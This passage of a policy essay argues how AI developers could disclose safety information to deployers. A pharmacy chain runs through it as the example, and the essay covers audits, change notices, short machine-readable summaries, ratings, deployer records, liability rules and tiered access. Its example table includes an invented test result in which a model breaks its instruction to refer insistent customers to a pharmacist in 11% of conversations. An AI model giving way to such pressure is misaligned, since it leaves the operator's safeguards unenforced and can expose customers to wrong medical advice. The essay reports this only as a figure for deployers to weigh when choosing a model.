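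### Independent checks at the developer

Even a precise figure is of little use if the reader doesn't believe it. Smelter audits are the best precedent for verifying disclosures, since certified smelters appeared in more companies' supply chains and one audit could serve a thousand customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar audits for the developers of the most capable models. Auditors would use secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security. The proposal covers unintended behaviour, including false medical information, as well as deliberate misuse.

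The paper defines four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for leading developers, auditors see more internal information and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. A deployer who knows the level can judge how much weight to put on the audit, which buyers could not do with many factory certificates.

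Some outside checks already exist. The research organisation METR evaluates leading models, sometimes in partnership with Anthropic and OpenAI, and reviews developers' risk assessments. Its page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists reports on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 from June and September 2026. METR studies whether models could act autonomously in dangerous ways, so its reports would not help a pharmacist choose between two models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.

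Audits have an obvious weakness because the developer usually pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving to or from the industry. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. These precautions are sensible, but good auditors are scarce, and a rush to meet a legal deadline could produce certificates as unreliable as the one the Ali Enterprises factory had. Brundage also has an interest in the proposal's success because he founded AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026).

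### Notice of changes and serious faults

A deployer may have read and understood a document about a model version it no longer runs. EU law already requires chemical suppliers to send updated safety sheets to recent customers, and AI developers could do the same for deployers. They should announce planned changes early enough for deployers to test the new version. They should report serious faults immediately and include a precaution deployers can take until the fault is fixed. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings expire automatically when the conditions behind them no longer hold.

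Customers would start ignoring notices if they received one for every small adjustment, so a rule needs a threshold. Suppose the developer asks each version 2,000 questions about children's doses and the error rate is about 4%. The margin of error for the difference between two versions is then

1.96 × √(2 × 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 2,000) = 1.2 percentage points.

If developers had to give notice of every half-point change, the notices would often reflect chance variation. A developer would need about 24,000 questions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small.

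Developers already have a routine for security flaws, in which whoever finds one reports it privately before anyone publishes it. For other kinds of incident, Pratt and Tanjaya's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* found little sign that companies share summaries of what they learn from monitoring. There are no agreed templates, and each company can say reporting is somebody else's job. The company that builds an app may have evidence of harm but be unable to share it because of privacy rules or competition. A useful system would therefore also let companies that use a model report problems to its developer. For example, a pharmacy could report a wrong dose, and the developer would check the report and warn other pharmacies.

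Developers have good reason to delay a notice that would teach attackers how to exploit a flaw, though they could still tell customers to switch off a feature without explaining the attack. That reason doesn't apply when a model gives an outdated drug dose, because no attacker is involved. The larger burden is keeping an old version running while customers test the new one.

### A short form that software can read

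System cards are too long for many readers. Winecoff and Bogen note that technical reports on models can exceed 50 pages and suit AI researchers better than other readers. A deployer needs a summary of a page or two, with the information in a fixed order and a link to the full report.

The Regulatory Review's essay proposed keeping the hospital model card but making it machine-readable, with a version number and a standard connection through which hospitals' software could fetch it. A hospital could then automatically find every tool whose developer had missed a scheduled update. CycloneDX, a common format for listing software components, already provides some of the technical groundwork. It has had fields for a model's performance and limitations since 2023.

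A form with fixed headings would help small firms most, because they have the least time to read. But safety data sheets have had fixed headings for years and are still often wrong, and developers can put stock wording into any free-text box. A form that requires the number of test questions, the number of wrong answers and the date leaves less room for evasion than one with a box called "limitations". It may also miss an unusual danger, so it needs one open question, though developers will sometimes give no useful answer.

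### Ratings by intermediaries

Many readers find a comparison easier to use than the documents behind it, and suppliers with poor new ratings have lost contracts. Maciá found that companies with good scores from a non-profit had higher revenue. She concludes from this that disclosure laws should cover only the companies with the highest stakes, and that the SEC may not be the best body to run them. She also suggests asking about companies' procedures instead of their results. That makes sense for minerals, because a company often cannot establish where they came from. It would be poor advice for AI, because a developer can measure how often its model misstates a dose, and could avoid giving that number if asked only about its procedures.

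The Future of Life Institute's index rates AI companies on safety. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded the companies on public documents and survey answers, and the final grades are averages of their assessments. Anthropic led five of the six areas. eWeek warns that a strong score for disclosure or governance does not show how a model will behave in a particular deployment. A pharmacy chain that chose the highest-graded company would still need to run its own tests.

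A pharmacists' association could produce a more useful rating by testing models on medicines questions and publishing the results. If the work cost $200,000 a year, 400 members could pay $500 each, far less than one pharmacy would spend on its own test. Pharmacies that didn't contribute would also benefit, so the association might struggle to raise the money. If developers paid instead, they would gain influence over the rating.

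### A record of how the deployer used the information

Companies often launch without considering the disclosures they receive. For high-stakes uses, a law could make the deployer record who read the disclosure, what they decided because of it and which risks they accepted. A regulator could ask for the record after an accident, so somebody at the company would have a reason to read the disclosure before launch.

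Barrett and colleagues have designed a demanding version, in which the person who approves a deployment writes a statement claiming to understand the system and the safety argument well enough to decide. Evidence for the claim includes being able to explain the argument, predict what would happen in new circumstances, and challenge and revise the argument. The person also states what they do not understand and whether it matters. The researchers have drawn up tests of this understanding but have not yet tried them on decision-makers.

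Records also help after launch. *SAFESHIELD* (2026) proposes software that logs each safety decision made while a system is running, including who was responsible, which policy applied, what evidence the system consulted and what happened. Nonalgorithmic gives an example of what such records can reveal, from a Medicare pilot that uses AI to decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the other 38% and approved 58% of those (22 ÷ 38), which raised the overall approval rate to 84%. The public learned this only because the government kept records and a campaign group sued to get them.

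This paperwork would burden a small firm, which is a reason to limit the duty to dangerous uses and the record to a page. The American College of Physicians (2026) asked for a similar risk-based approach when it commented on the hospital model card. A worse problem is that staff can now use an AI system to write a convincing record of a review that never took place, a concern Barrett and colleagues raise about safety documents in general. An inspector would therefore have to talk to the person who signed the record.

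### Penalties for false statements and protection for honest ones

Under most current rules, vague wording is legally safest for a developer, because even a true figure may help someone sue it. Penalties for lying strengthen the incentive to be vague unless the law also penalises uninformative answers and protects candid ones.

California's SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A fuller rule could also establish that a developer's published error rate does not prove negligence on its own. Similarly, claimants in American courts generally cannot use later repairs to prove that the original product was defective. In aviation, the regulator usually waives penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential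 system run by NASA.

There is little direct evidence on whether such protection would make AI developers more open. Maciá cites an experiment in which readers found managers who promptly disclosed bad news more credible than those who promptly disclosed good news, so candour may bring some reward even without legal protection. The protection must also be narrow. If disclosing a danger on page 90 excused the developer from fixing it, an injured child's parents would be worse off than before. The law should protect the admission but still hold the developer liable for how it dealt with the fault.

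### Who should see which details

Trade secrets and attack methods are good reasons to keep some information from the public, but weak reasons to keep it from everybody. Tiered access divides a disclosure among three groups of readers:

- The public sees error rates for each use, the settings, the list of missing tests and a summary of any audit.
- Deployers see more under contract, such as examples of wrong answers and results on their own questions, and promise to keep them secret.
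- Regulators see everything, including successful attacks and details of training.

This arrangement partly exists. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes how, under the EU's AI Act, a model's developer gives a company such as a bank the required documentation and can provide more information by written agreement. Nonalgorithmic advises American hospitals to write the 31 facts into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again at every update. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full audit reports to the developer's board, its executives and sometimes regulators, while outsiders might get a summary or a redacted version. They do not list deployers as recipients of the full report, though a deployer may be deciding whether to trust the model with patients.

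Contracts favour large customers, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model may have no contract at all. Secrecy can also stop one pharmacy from warning another about a fault. A law could reduce the unfairness by requiring a developer that gives a safety result to one deployer to offer it on the same terms to all others with the same use. But a result shared with thousands of pharmacies in the second tier would not stay secret for long, so developers should reserve that tier for real secrets.

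The third tier works only if regulators read what they receive, and Colorado has budgeted for less than half of one full-time position. Any system of access can also provide only the results that someone has measured.

### Rewriting a safety passage for the pharmacy chain

Here is an invented example of a familiar kind of disclosure: "We evaluated the model on a wide range of health topics with input from medical experts. It performs strongly but may occasionally give inaccurate information. Customers should assess its suitability and apply appropriate safeguards."

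The following entry could replace it. All of its figures are invented too.

| What the entry says | Decision it could change |
|---|---|
| Tested: version 3.2, through the API, with the medical filter on and a published set of instructions for pharmacies | Delay the launch if the chain will use another version or cannot use the filter |
| Adult doses: 18 wrong answers to 2,000 questions (0.9%) | Let the assistant answer these questions alone, or not |
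| Children's doses: 84 wrong answers to 2,000 questions (4.2%) | Require a pharmacist to review every answer about a child |
| Drug combinations: missed 60 of 1,000 dangerous pairs (6%) | Add a filter that checks each pair against the medicines database |
| Insistent customers: broke the instruction to refer them to a pharmacist in 110 of 1,000 conversations (11%) | Choose another model if one does much better on the same test |
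| Not tested: photographs of prescriptions; languages other than English | Delay those features until the chain has tested them |
| Independent check: an outside laboratory repeated 400 of the questions on children and found 19 wrong answers (4.75%) | Rely on the developer's figure instead of paying for a repeat |
| Changes: version 3.2 available until 30 June 2027; 30 days' notice of any replacement | Schedule tests of the next version before this one disappears |

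The entry fits on a page, and a program could read most of it. It reveals how often insistent customers succeeded but not what they wrote, so it gives an attacker little help.

The chain can also use the figures to plan. Suppose it expects 10,000 dosing questions a month, half of them about children. If the error rates in use match those in the test, it can expect 5,000 × 4.2% = 210 wrong answers about children and 5,000 × 0.9% = 45 about adults. If it sent every question about a child to a pharmacist, pharmacists could catch 210 of the 255 errors, or 82%. At two minutes a question, this would take about 167 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. The chain might decide that the assistant is still worthwhile, or that it should answer only questions about adults' doses and opening hours.

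The deploying company would also need to know how often staff on its telephone line give a wrong dose, a figure the developer cannot supply. If staff are wrong 5% of the time, delaying the assistant could leave customers worse off.

### How strong the evidence is, and what the law includes

The table ranks the features by the strength of the evidence that they change decisions. The order is a matter of judgement, and the differences in the lower half are small. A low-ranked feature may still be worth adopting if it takes little effort, as a list of missing tests does.

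| Feature | Evidence | Laws and codes that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | Moderate: more companies listed smelters after certification | No general duty; the EU's voluntary code calls for outside evaluation of systemic-risk models, with exceptions |
| Ratings by intermediaries | Moderate: poorly rated suppliers lost contracts | None requires them |
| Short, fixed format | Mixed: fixed headings help readers find facts, but errors and misunderstanding persist | EU code's documentation form, which need not be machine-readable; US hospital model card until 28 December 2026 |
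| Results by type of use, with settings | Indirect: averages can hide large differences between uses | EU Article 13 in part, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028; US hospital model card until 28 December 2026 |
| Notice of changes and faults | Indirect: chemical law requires it, but its effect on customers is unmeasured | Colorado, for material updates, from January 2027; EU Article 20, for high-risk systems that break the rules, once those rules apply |
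| Common test method | Indirect: shared surveys saved work, but the reports remained hard to compare | None for safety results given to deployers |
| Deployer's record of use | Weak: proposals and single examples | EU Article 27 in part, for some deployers of high-risk systems, once those rules apply |
| Statement of what was not tested | Weak: mostly reasoning, with a similar form in use at hospitals | None directly; a question under the EU code may draw out the answer |
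| Penalties for falsehood, protection for admissions | Weak for AI: analogies from aviation and court rules | California SB 53 in part, for statements about catastrophic risk |
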